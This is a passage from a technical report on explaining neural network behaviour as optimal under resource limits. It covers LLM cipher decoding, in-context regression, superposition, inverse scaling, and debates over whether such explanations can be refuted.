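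An ideal predictor with no limits could also prefer "changed" to "chanted", but only if it suspected a typing mistake and "changed" were far more probable. The two coded words differ by one letter. If one letter in a thousand is mistyped, and each of the other 25 letters is equally likely to replace it, "changed" would have to be about 25,000 times as probable as "chanted". The explanation therefore needs a limit, which is the quality of the model's decoding. Given that limit, leaning towards probable sentences is sensible, because most messages people encode are ordinary sentences. The recognition model of Dasgupta and colleagues neglects evidence for a similar reason. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classifies the account as a computational-level analysis, and the derivation includes no limit on width, depth or memory.

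McCoy and colleagues attribute the poor decoding mainly to lack of practice. They counted shifts in C4, a public collection of web text, and found that shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with these shifts and fewer than 3% with any other shift. If lack of practice is the cause, the scarce resource is training examples, and the errors would count as optimisation error in the terms used for small networks. But the study did not measure the noise in any model's estimates. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models text would probably be sensitive to the probability of its output, so the effect isn't specific to next-word prediction. Their improbable messages were also shuffled sentences, so they were ungrammatical as well as improbable. The intermediate set, which was grammatical but odd, partly deals with this concern.

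Training for reasoning did not fully remove the effect in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), in which McCoy and colleagues repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed, but it reopened when the researchers made the tasks harder. o1 was almost equally accurate at forming acronyms from the first letters of words (100%) and from the second letters (99.9%), but it used far more hidden reasoning tokens for the second letters. This resembles the adaptive use of resources that Hu and colleagues looked for, and the extra tokens may have kept accuracy high on the rarer task.

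McCoy and colleagues suggest that the remaining effect may arise because the model favours probable text as it writes its reasoning, or because it favours chains of reasoning that lead to plausible answers. They couldn't tell which, because OpenAI hides the chains. They also argue that both results fit their approach, since training for reasoning should improve performance on these tasks and training on next-word prediction should leave a trace. That is reasonable, but because we don't know how much each stage contributed, the argument would have fit either a large effect or a small one.

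Newer tests show that at least part of the difficulty with rare ciphers can be overcome without changing the model's weights. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that automatically generated task instructions helped large models more on uncommon shifts than on common ones, possibly because the instructions explained what to do when a letter passes the end of the alphabet. They also helped weaker reasoning models, including o3-mini at low effort. If a model follows a more accurate procedure when given better instructions, with the same weights, it already had the capacity to do so.

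In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) tried to measure a prior instead of assuming one. They gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which of the 26 possible shifts of the alphabet had produced each one. Random strings favour no shift, so any consistent preference must come from the model. Cheng and colleagues took the probabilities that a model gave to the shifts and, in effect, averaged them on a logarithmic scale over many strings. The resulting priors were clearly uneven and differed between models. Cheng and colleagues describe the prior as a summary of behaviour and don't claim that the models do Bayesian inference. The differences are hard to explain only by how common each shift is on the Internet, because models trained on similar text should then have similar preferences.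 Comparing each prior with the frequency of shifts in that model's own training data would test this explanation, but outsiders usually don't have that data.

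## What do these accounts predict for larger networks?

If a limit causes an error, loosening the limit should reduce the error. To predict how a larger network will behave, a theorist identifies the binding limit, the one whose loosening would lower the loss of the constrained optimum, and recomputes the optimum with that limit loosened. The larger trained network should behave like the new optimum. Errors caused by the limit should shrink in the order the calculation predicts. Errors that come from the objective or the data should remain, because the larger network trains on the same objective and data.

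A larger network can usually copy a smaller one by setting its extra weights to zero, so the lowest loss achievable under the resource limits can't rise with size. If a larger network does worse on its own training distribution, its optimisation error, the gap between its loss and that minimum, must have grown. If it does worse only on some other task, doing better on the training objective must no longer mean doing better on that task.

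### Adding gradient steps

In the simplest regression task, with one number per example and no noise, the best gradient step on ten examples leaves a loss of 1/6 and the best two steps leave 1/21. The same calculation works for any number of steps. After k steps of sizes a₁ to a_k, the error is p(S)wx, where S is the average squared input and

p(S) = (1 − a₁S)(1 − a₂S)...(1 − a_kS)

This is a polynomial p of degree k that equals 1 at S = 0, and the loss is E[p(S)²]. To minimise the loss, we can write p as c₀q₀ + c₁q₁ + ... + c_kq_k, where each q_j is a polynomial of degree j with a mean square of 1, and the average product of any two different q's is zero. The loss is then the sum of the c_j², and the condition at S = 0 becomes Σc_jq_j(0) = 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the smallest possible loss is 1/Σq_j(0)².

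For normally distributed inputs, the q's are rescaled Laguerre polynomials, a standard family whose values at zero are known. With n = 10, the squares q_j(0)² are 1, 5, 15, 35 and 70 for j = 0 to 4. Their running totals are 6, 21, 56 and 126 for one to four steps. For any even n the totals are binomial coefficients, so

**smallest loss after k steps = 1 / (k + n/2 choose k)**

Gradient descent can reach this minimum because the best polynomial has k positive real roots, and each root is the reciprocal of a step size. For three steps, the sizes are about 0.38, 0.68 and 1.44.

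The best polynomial also predicts the output on particular prompts. The last two columns give the output as a multiple of the right answer:

| Layers | Loss | All ten inputs are 0.5 | All ten inputs are 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/6 | 0.21 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 1/21 | 0.38 | −2.9 |
| 3 | 1/56 | 0.52 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 1/126 | 0.63 | −1.5 |

Each added layer brings the output closer to the right answer when the inputs are small, but when they are large, the output swings from one side of the answer to the other and is still badly wrong with four layers. About one training prompt in 110 has an average squared input as low as 0.25, but only about one in 59,000 has an average as high as 4, so errors on the large inputs add almost nothing to the training loss. Even when depth is what limits the network's accuracy, adding layers mostly removes the errors that matter to the training loss.

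### Relaxing the wrong class

The formula assumes that each added layer takes one more plain gradient step. Two linear-attention layers that can also rescale the inputs reach a loss of 0.022, close to the 1/56 that three plain steps reach. Their error is a polynomial of degree 4 in S, so the formula for four steps gives a floor of 1/126 on their loss. For three such layers, the degree is 13 and the floor is 1/8,568. Counting one gradient step per layer would put the floor for three layers at 1/56, about 150 times too high.

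In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a gap of this kind in trained networks. They compared the layers of a 12-layer transformer with gradient descent and with an iterative form of Newton's method, which improves an estimate M of 1/S by replacing it with 2M − M²S. Each replacement squares the remaining error, 1 − MS, while gradient descent with a fixed step multiplies the error by the same factor each time. Starting from an error of 0.5, three rounds of gradient descent that each halve the error leave 0.0625, while three rounds of Newton's method leave 0.0039.

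The network received up to 40 examples of 20 numbers each. Fu and colleagues retrained the final readout at every layer to see what the network would predict if it stopped there. From about layer 3 to layer 9, each layer made as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

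They then gave half of the directions in the inputs 100 times the variance of the other half. A gradient step has to be small enough for the high-variance directions, so it removes only about 1% of the error in the others. Removing 99% of that error would take 458 steps, whereas squaring the remaining fraction each round would take nine rounds. In the experiment, gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer matched about 21 Newton iterations, the same as on the easier data.

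These results rule out the network taking one plain gradient step per layer, but they don't identify its algorithm. Fu and colleagues say only that it approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss. BFGS, another such method, matched the layers in a similar way. They also proved that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. The construction in their proof uses a different kind of attention from the trained network's, and the trained layers went about three times as fast, so the construction would have been a poor guide to what extra depth could do.

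### From one estimator to another

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues had already studied how a transformer's method changes with its size in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022). They trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on noise-free regression with eight numbers per example, and compared the predictions with those of standard methods. For each depth they searched for the best width and number of heads, so the comparison comes closer to testing the best network of that depth. They concentrated on prompts with fewer than eight examples, where the standard methods disagree because many sets of hidden weights fit the examples perfectly.

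One-layer networks behaved most like a single step of gradient descent, though the match was not close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares, which here picks the smallest weights that fit the examples. This is also the Bayes-optimal choice when the hidden weights are normally distributed and there is no noise. Deeper networks therefore came closer to the optimum for unlimited resources, as the relaxation argument implies.

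The intermediate stage is harder to interpret. Of the handful of textbook methods compared, ridge regression was the closest match, but nobody had derived it as the best that two to four layers can do on this task. The answers contained no noise, so an ideal learner had no reason to shrink its estimates as ridge regression does. Taking a limited number of gradient steps also pulls estimates towards zero when the inputs are small, so the networks may resemble ridge regression only because their computation is unfinished. When Akyürek and colleagues added noise, their large networks matched the ridge regression that is Bayes-optimal for that noise level. The remaining error in that case comes from the data, so more depth or width would not remove it.

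Increasing the width produced a similar shift. The networks came close to ridge regression at a width of about 16 for eight-number inputs and about 32 for sixteen-number inputs, so the required width roughly doubled when the input size doubled. The construction that Akyürek and colleagues had proved for this method would need four times the width, because its width grows with the square of the input size. Fu and colleagues likewise found that a width of 32 was enough to imitate least squares for 20-number inputs, but smaller widths failed.

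### Packing features into a fixed width

A theory of width in language models has to explain how a few thousand numbers can represent tens of thousands of tokens. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The paper's small model compresses a list of features, each appearing with its own frequency, into m numbers and is trained to reconstruct the list from them.

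A network can spend its m dimensions in two ways. Under weak superposition it stores the most frequent features cleanly and ignores the rest, so the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. If the frequency of the feature with rank i is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). Under strong superposition it represents every feature and accepts interference between them. For ν directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least

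(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

which is close to 1/m when ν is much larger than m. With 50,000 features, the bound is 0.00098 for a width of 1,000 and 0.00048 for a width of 2,000. The loss from interference should therefore halve when the width doubles, whatever the frequencies, unless they fall off very steeply with rank.

Widening a weakly superposed network should add the next most frequent features without helping the rarest, while widening a strongly superposed one should reduce interference for nearly all features at once. Liu, Liu and Gore switched between these regimes by changing the weight decay. At equal width, the networks with stronger superposition had lower loss.

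They then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token as a feature. The average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the network's width. They fitted the loss as a part proportional to 1/m^a plus a constant that doesn't depend on width. The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, slightly below the predicted 1. At that rate, doubling the width cuts the first part to 53% of its value. They suggest that the constant may reflect the uncertainty of language itself. In this report's terms, the first part behaves like approximation error, and the constant includes the loss of the Bayes-optimal predictor.

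The geometry gives the exponent without using data from language models, which makes it a better prediction than the effect of width on the complexity penalty of Wurgaft and colleagues, which was fitted. But the test doesn't isolate width, because larger models in these families are also deeper. Liu, Liu and Gore argue that the loss from too little depth probably falls at a similar rate in this range, since designers balance width and depth. They expect depth to matter more between 70 billion and 700 billion parameters, where models have mainly grown deeper. Extrapolating from the smaller models could then fail because width would no longer be the main limit. They also did not solve their small model exactly or explain why language models end up strongly superposed, so their account describes a good use of limited width but doesn't prove that it is the best.

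### When larger models do worse

Lower training loss doesn't guarantee better performance on the task that people care about, and the regression example can show why. Suppose a mistake multiplies by c the answers against which training scores the network, while the examples in the prompt stay correct. The best k-step network then learns to multiply its output by c. If L_k is its loss with correct scoring, its loss on the true answers is

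(c − 1)² + c(2 − c)L_k

With c = 1.5, going from one layer to four reduces this loss from 0.375 to 0.256, but it can never fall below 0.25. With c = 3, the loss rises from 3.5 to 3.98, because a deeper network reproduces the mistake more closely. In both cases the training loss falls with each added layer.

Inverse scaling means that performance gets worse at larger scale. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to find examples, described in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). From 99 submissions they chose 11 tasks on which language models generally got worse with more training compute, and sorted them by likely cause. In one task, the model must repeat a sentence that contains a typing error, and larger models tended to correct the error. This resembles GPT-4's preference for probable outputs when it decodes ciphers. In another, the model sees ten bets that turned out as their odds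 suggested, then must judge a bet that was won against the odds. Small models guessed, while larger ones picked up the misleading pattern and judged the bet by its result.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the same tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. On six tasks performance fell and then rose again with size, on one it rose throughout, and on four it kept falling:

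| Cause proposed by McKenzie and colleagues | Better at the largest size | Still getting worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorised text outweighs the prompt | Repeat a sentence with an error; end a famous quotation differently | Use a symbol's new meaning; ignore instructions that come later |
| Imitation of flaws in the training text | Infer that P is false from "if P then Q" and "not Q" | None |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Answer negated questions; round to significant figures | Break a repeated pattern; choose the more informative fact |
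| Misleading examples in the prompt | Judge a bet by its odds; solve an equation after many with the same answer | None |

On several of these tasks, though, the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest. Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor an easier one that resembles it, medium models can do only the easier one, and large models can do the real one. Loosening a resource limit would produce this pattern if the easier task needs fewer resources. But they didn't test the explanation, and only two of the four tasks assigned to that cause recovered, so the table doesn't support a simple version of it. If imitation of flawed text were a fixed error of the objective, performance on the inference about P should not have recovered at all.

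The failures could also be fixed without a larger network. When Wei and colleagues put one solved example in the prompt, accuracy no longer fell steadily with network size on any of the four remaining tasks. When the example included written reasoning, accuracy on the inference about P was almost perfect at every size. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 longer to reason on nine of the contest tasks, and accuracy mostly stayed flat or improved. The same paper reports other tasks on which longer reasoning, which uses more computation, lowered accuracy.

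Training can also produce a dip that is unrelated to the optimum. In a counting task from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), average accuracy fell and then rose as networks of fixed depth got wider. The dip came from a change in how often training succeeded. Among the runs that reached at least 50% accuracy, wider networks were always better. Extra width cannot make the best solution worse, but a theorist who compared only the averages would conclude that it had.

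Newer evidence suggests that searching for tasks on which larger models do worse can easily mislead. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) found 375 comparisons in four families of vision-language models in which a larger model did worse on part of a benchmark, although overall accuracy mostly rose with size. In 87% of the 171 combinations of model family and subtask involved, accuracy went up and down with size instead of steadily declining. The smallest gap that counted as a case could be 25 percentage points on a subtask with 20 questions, or 0.45 points on one with 1,109, so some cases may be noise. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that small models beat large ones by 66.1% to 41.5% on 115 of 1,485 problems. It selected those problems because the small models did better on them, and that selection would produce a gap between any two groups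 of models with some randomness in their answers.

### Systematic and random errors

The regression networks' errors are entirely systematic, because a network always gives the same wrong answer to the same prompt. A language model that samples its words can give a different answer each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divide a model's error into bias, which measures how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which measures how much its answers differ between attempts. They define incoherence as variance divided by total error.

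The share of error due to variance can rise while the model improves. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.4 and a variance of 0.2, and each tenfold increase in size halves the squared bias but reduces the variance by only 30%. After two such increases, the total error falls from 0.6 to 0.198, and the share due to variance rises from 33% to 49%.

Hägele and colleagues measured bias and variance in Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, using general-knowledge questions grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. The share of error due to variance, called incoherence, fell with size on the easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest was noisy. In separate tests of several leading 2025 models, incoherence grew with the length of the reasoning. Averaging several answers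 from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged.

They also trained transformers of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The training loss fell smoothly as a power of network size. But when the networks ran on their own outputs, increasing their size reduced the bias much faster than the variance. In training, each prediction started from a state the algorithm had visited, whereas at test time small errors could build up from step to step. Predicting how the larger networks behave would therefore require the optimum for a whole run, but training had optimised only single steps.

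Hägele and colleagues divide bias further into the model's average deviation from its training objective and the objective's deviation from what its designers intended. They believed their tasks contained little of the second kind, so their results don't show how it changes with model size. If larger models reduce variance and their deviation from the objective towards zero, nearly all the remaining error would come from the mistake in the objective, just as only (c − 1)² remains in the regression example as layers are added.

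## Can an explanation by constrained optimality be refuted?

Fu and colleagues found that some layers of a trained transformer made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps, which ruled out the idea that each layer takes one plain gradient step. But a theorist could still claim that the network was the best in a larger class of architectures than anyone had considered. If theorists can always reply this way, no experiment can show that a network, or a person, falls short of the best possible under its limits.

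### The charge

Written out, the argument against such explanations has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Any behaviour is optimal under some set of limits.
2. The theorist may revise the limits after seeing the data.
3. So no data count against the claim that the behaviour is optimal under limits.

The first premise is trivially true, because if the limits allow a system to run only the program it does run, that program is the best one available. Less extreme assumptions usually work too. Suppose a blood test detects 99.5% of cancers, gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy people, and 0.5% of the people tested have cancer. Someone who tests positive then has a 33% chance of having cancer. On problems like this, most doctors give an answer close to the detection rate. Yet 99.5% is exactly right for a doctor who assumes that two thirds of the people tested have cancer, and any other answer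 between 0 and 100% is right under some other assumption about how common cancer is. A theorist who doesn't want to change the doctor's assumptions can instead suppose that the doctor has no capacity left to take base rates into account.

The cancer test comes from Bowers and Davis's 2012 paper *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, which criticized theories that treat the mind as a near-optimal Bayesian reasoner. Theorists can alter the prior beliefs, likelihoods and utilities in such a model, and Bowers and Davis suspected that if the data had come out differently, someone would have built a different model that still showed the mind to be near-optimal. They were criticizing rational analysis without resource limits, and adding limits gives a theorist one more thing to adjust. But they also objected that the method ignores processing and biology, which theorists who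 include resource limits take into account.

*The myth of the Bayesian brain* repeats this complaint about theories of the brain, where researchers can adjust priors after the fact to fit any observation. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* describes how a trade-off can rescue a failed claim. Some neuroscientists proposed that brain activity always sits exactly on the border between order and disorder, where it would transmit and store information best. When the evidence showed that it doesn't, the claim became that the brain trades off the benefits of the border against those of flexibility or stability. The article instead proposes that brain activity avoids too much inhibition and too much excitation, and is not optimal beyond that.

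In *The importance of constraints on constraints*, Bates, Sims and Jacobs (2020) object that Lieder and Griffiths's method puts no limits on what can count as a limit. Researchers may assume that time is scarce when they model decisions, that people can handle only a few variables when they model reasoning, and that communication takes effort when they model language. What they learn about the limit in one area then doesn't restrict what they can assume in another. Bates and colleagues propose a single limit for all of them, the amount of information that a mental representation can carry. Someone whose visual memory has a high capacity can recall the details of a picture, while someone with a low capacity recalls only that a boy was eating an apple. This proposal would remove much of the researchers' freedom to choose limits, but a capacity in bits doesn't describe every limit. A deadline,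 for example, restricts how many steps a person can carry out on information she already holds.

Another commentator on Lieder and Griffiths's article set a stricter standard: researchers can claim that people really are rational only if they specify the model in advance and fit no free parameters. For example, people give too little weight to probabilities that an experimenter states. They might be deciding optimally with a distorted sense of probability, or deciding badly with a more accurate one. If a researcher estimates the distortion from people's choices, the model can fit those choices either way.

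### Goals are uncertain too

So far we have fixed the goal and let only the limits vary. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could infer both from behaviour. They asked because one proposal for building AI systems that respect human values is to have them infer those values by watching people. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner. The reward function gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's rationality, biases and limits.

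Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that an observer already knew what a person would do in every situation. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. This is true because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever its reward function is. Suppose a woman always chooses tea over coffee. She may like tea and choose well, hate tea and reliably choose what she likes least, or have no preference and act that way anyway. All three accounts predict every choice she will ever make, so watching her longer doesn't show which is true.

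Requiring the planner to be optimal under limits rules out the woman who chooses what she hates, but a theorist can still explain any behaviour by assuming a goal that rewards only that behaviour. The behaviour is then optimal under every set of limits that permits it, so it gives no evidence about which of those sets applies.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't help either. A short program can compute the behaviour from a planner and a reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A planner that always produces the observed behaviour, paired with a reward of zero, is among the simplest pairs because it adds almost nothing to a description of the behaviour. The pair that most people would consider correct has to separate the person's goals from her mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes extra information. They also argue that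 reversing both the goals and the planner gives a pair with opposite values and about the same complexity. These results are only partly formal, because complexity depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the correct pair has the shortest code.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's view, observers need assumptions about goals or planning that they can't get from behaviour. They considered whether resource rationality could supply the assumptions about how people plan. They concluded that this seems extremely difficult in practice and would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, an assumption they reject.

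Such explanations are easier to test for networks than for people in one respect. A planner is a function from goals to behaviour, and we see a person's behaviour under only one set of goals. With a network, an engineer can retrain the same architecture with a different loss and see what changes. For the one-layer regression network with ten examples and no noise, the best step size is 0.83 under squared error, and a similar calculation gives 0.88 under absolute error. If the network did the same thing whatever its loss, the step size would not change, so retraining could refute that view.

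Outsiders can't do this with a large language model. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) separates bad reasoning from bad values by defining irrationality as the difference in utility between a model's reasoning strategy and its rational counterpart. This definition requires a specified utility, which, by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, can't be determined from the model's answers alone.

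### Models, frameworks and measured limits

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, answered Bowers and Davis by distinguishing models from frameworks. An experiment can refute a model, which makes particular assumptions about one phenomenon, but it can't directly refute a framework, which is a set of tools for making models. They pointed out that no experiment can directly refute the germ theory of disease or evolution by natural selection either. Frameworks succeed or fail by whether their models lead to new, correct predictions or keep needing repairs.

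They also argued that Bayesian models seem unusually flexible partly because their assumptions are explicit. Many network models of reading use the logarithm of a word's frequency because it fits the data, whereas Bayesian models include frequency because common words are more probable before the reader sees anything.

The distinction between models and frameworks defeats the argument's conclusion only if researchers stick to that distinction. In their rejoinder, Bowers and Davis (2012) objected that, in practice, researchers treat the success of a Bayesian model as evidence that people are optimal.

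Lieder and Griffiths admit that step 5 of their method, in which the analyst revises the assumed limits, is risky because careless assumptions could make irrational behaviour look sensible. Their main defence is that limits are real properties of the brain, such as processing speed or working memory capacity, which researchers can in principle measure separately. When researchers have to estimate a limit from behaviour instead, they should judge the model by how well it predicts phenomena it was not designed to capture.

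Some invented numbers show why this rule is useful. Suppose each limit a theorist might assume has a 20% chance of reproducing a pattern by luck. If she tries ten, she has an 89% chance of finding at least one that fits. If she then has to predict an unrelated pattern with the limit she found, her chance of succeeding by luck is only 20%.

Lieder and Griffiths also say that people count as resource-rational only if their heuristics are optimal under their actual limits, not hypothetical ones. They concede that these limits are still so hard to measure that resource-rational models can be difficult to refute in practice. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts resource-rational analysis as a research method but not as a standard for judging how rational people are.

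### Assuming as few limits as possible

*A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) defines a limit as any psychological factor that lowers performance on a given task in a given environment. By this definition, everyone does the best they can under their limits. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that this general assumption of optimality is unfalsifiable and sees that as an advantage, because a failed prediction must then come from a mistaken claim about which limits apply.

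The order in which researchers consider the limits then matters. A single failure shows that someone has a limit, but no amount of success shows that they have none, because a harder test might still come. A researcher who assumes no limits until a failure occurs will therefore eventually be right whether or not the person has limits, while one who assumes a limit until it is disproved will never correct that assumption if it is wrong.

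Fleig-Goldstein extends this to longer lists of limits by comparing them with curves. If a law is quadratic, no measurement will refute a cubic with a tiny extra term, but if the law is cubic, precise enough measurements will refute every quadratic. A scientist should therefore start with the simplest curve. Similarly, someone who starts with few limits and adds another only when the data require it will end up with the true list and won't abandon it. This works only if the lists are nested, each containing the limits of the one before, and limited memory and limited energy, for example, can't be ranked against each other. Researchers must also be able to restore the starting conditions, so that running one experiment doesn't rule out another.

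Networks meet the last condition better than people do, because an engineer can restore a network to an earlier state by loading a saved copy of its weights. A psychologist can't return someone to the state she was in before she learned a list of words, so Fleig-Goldstein recommends testing new people and asking what they have in common.

The LSTM that Lan and colleagues trained to count letters is a good test of the rest of the argument. Suppose a tester starts by assuming that the network has no limits. It counts correctly on every string with up to 72 a's, which supports the assumption, and fails at 73, which refutes it. So far the method works as described, although a tester who stopped at 50 would have missed the failure. Fleig-Goldstein allows researchers to identify a limit by the conditions under which performance breaks down, so the tester can now add the limit "cannot count past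 72". But a network of the same size with hand-set weights counts correctly at any length, so size doesn't cause the failure. The limit comes from the weights that training happened to produce, and calling the network optimal given that limit doesn't help anyone predict where another LSTM will fail.

Fleig-Goldstein's own example has the same problem. The last of its four limits, "inappropriate sampling resource allocation", means drawing too few samples when there is energy for more. Most critics would call that a failure to use resources well. Once it counts as a limit, we can no longer distinguish having few resources from using them badly.

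Limits can also interact. When the task is to follow a chain of links, a narrow transformer can follow the whole chain if it has enough layers, and a shallow one can if it is wide enough. Only a network that is both narrow and shallow fails. A tester who adds one limit at a time would find that neither limit alone predicts failure. She could treat "narrow and shallow" as a single limit and still test from fewer limits to more, but she would have to know to combine them, and researchers learned this by analysing the architecture.

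### When the resources are known

An experimenter fixes a small network's architecture and training data before training begins, so a theorist can't revise them afterwards. The claim that the trained network is the constrained optimum can then be refuted by finding other weights for the same architecture with a lower expected loss. Lan and colleagues' hand-set LSTM has a lower expected loss than their trained one, because it is exactly right on the whole distribution. Psychologists can't refute a claim about a person this way, because nobody can set the connections in a brain.

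However, the two LSTMs have almost the same expected loss. Exact optimality is false, but near-optimality may be true, depending on how close counts as near. Almost no trained network reaches the constrained optimum exactly, so a theorist must set the tolerance in advance to make a testable claim.

An experimenter can also change the number of layers, heads or numbers per position and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. But theorists still have to infer some things, and each inference gives them back some of the freedom that critics object to.

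Training can penalize some solutions even when nobody has specified a penalty. When engineers penalize a reasoning model by 0.001 per token, the size of the penalty is known. When a network trained without an explicit penalty ends up with a simple solution, a theorist may say that training favors simple solutions, but she has to infer the strength of that bias from the solutions themselves. The bias can also depend on details such as the learning rate, which shifted the results of Wurgaft and colleagues.

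The theorist also chooses how to measure complexity or weight size, and this choice can change which solution is optimal. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied adds numbers using waves of 5 out of 56 frequencies. In a network of squaring neurons, the penalty could be the sum of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, each raised to the power q. Ordinary weight decay corresponds to q = 2, and the norm in Morwani and colleagues' theorem to q = 3. Using the five frequencies gives a larger normalised margin than using all 56 if q is below about 2.3, and a smaller one if q is above that. A theorist who chose q after counting the frequencies could therefore explain the use of either 5 or all 56 as the better solution.

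Effective capacity is the part of a network's nominal capacity that it can use after training. The architecture sets an upper bound on it, but the bound can be far too loose. For example, widening the larger of Raventós and colleagues' transformers didn't make it memorise longer lists of tasks, so something other than width must have limited it. A theorist who infers effective capacity from how much a network memorised can't use it to explain that amount, but she can use it to predict how the same network will do on another task.

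### How the accounts compare

The accounts of small networks and of human heuristics differ in how much their authors fixed before looking at the results:

| Account | Fixed beforehand | Fitted | New result predicted | What would have refuted it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One gradient step in one-layer regression (von Oswald and colleagues) | Architecture, data and loss, which determine the step size | Nothing | How the error grows on inputs larger than those in training | A different pattern of errors on those inputs |
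| Following links (Sanford and colleagues) | Number of layers | Nothing | The longest chain that each depth can follow | A five-layer network that follows 16 links |
| Additive beliefs (Piotrowski and colleagues) | Data-generating process, which determines how fast attention decays | The form of the equation, chosen after inspecting networks | A need for two heads when attention would have to alternate in sign | One head doing as well as two in that case |
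| Maximum margin (Morwani and colleagues) | Architecture, task and norm | Nothing | The size of the margin, and every frequency present | Missing frequencies, or a larger margin |
| Loss against complexity (Wurgaft and colleagues) | Two strategies, their losses and their compressed sizes | Three parameters per grid, plus a factor of five in three grids | Time until memorising takes over grows faster than the number of tasks | Time growing only in proportion to the number of tasks, or more slowly |
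| Short descriptions (Binz and colleagues) | Network design and task environments | One penalty per person | A different strategy in each environment | People using the same strategy in all of them |

The accounts with no fitted parameters concern networks simple enough for a theorist to derive the best solution, or at least a good construction and some evidence that training can't easily beat it. A result against the account of links would refute the claim that the construction is the best that networks of that size can do, but not the theorem, because the theorem holds only for long inputs.

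These explanations can involve many fitted values. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated 216 over their 72 grids, and Binz and colleagues estimated one for each of 79 people. The accounts can still be refuted. Even after Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula, the two longest fading times in their experiment were longer than it predicted. But such a miss hardly threatens the general idea of a trade-off, since the theorist can replace the exponent or the measure of complexity and keep the rest.

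### Rules for a fair test

Several practical rules follow for anyone who wants to test an account of this kind:

1. Write down the architecture class, the loss, the norm or complexity measure and the tolerance before training the network. If the account came from inspecting trained networks, test it on networks that nobody has looked at yet.
2. Calculate how much loss other plausible solutions would add. If they are within half a per cent of the optimum, neither a match nor a mismatch is strong evidence.
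3. Change one limit at a time, and then change pairs of limits together. Predict the size of the effect as well as its direction, since many accounts predict that a smaller network will do worse.
4. Estimate a free parameter once and keep it. A penalty estimated from one group of tasks should predict behaviour in another without a new fit.
5. Report every task and every version of the model. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* criticises Bayesian research on exactly these choices, of tasks and of models.
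6. Compare the account with rivals that don't assume optimality, and give them as many free parameters.

Bowers and Davis say that researchers often neglect the last rule and rarely test Bayesian theories against alternatives of this kind. An optimal reasoner and a reasonably good one will behave similarly on most tasks, so a good fit to the data can't show which one a person resembles. Griffiths and colleagues reply that such comparisons are common and list several, including one that tested Bayesian models against seven non-Bayesian ones.

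Rival explanations of a neural network can come from the way training works. For example, a neuron may settle on one frequency because its random starting weights favoured it, regardless of the final margin. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* recommends resource-rational analysis for AI systems, but also mentions that some advocates of neural networks think many aspects of human behaviour may have no functional explanation. A fair test of an optimality explanation should allow for the possibility that the behaviour has no functional explanation.

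The rival explanation also has to make a different prediction. In one-layer regression, a simple rival is that the network estimates w by averaging the products x_i y_i. This textbook estimate is right on average when the inputs have variance 1, and it amounts to a gradient step of size 1. With ten examples, the optimal step size is 0.83 and gives a loss of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the rival, so measuring a trained layer's step size can show which account is right. With 1,000 examples, the optimal step size is 0.998, so the same measurement could barely distinguish the two accounts.
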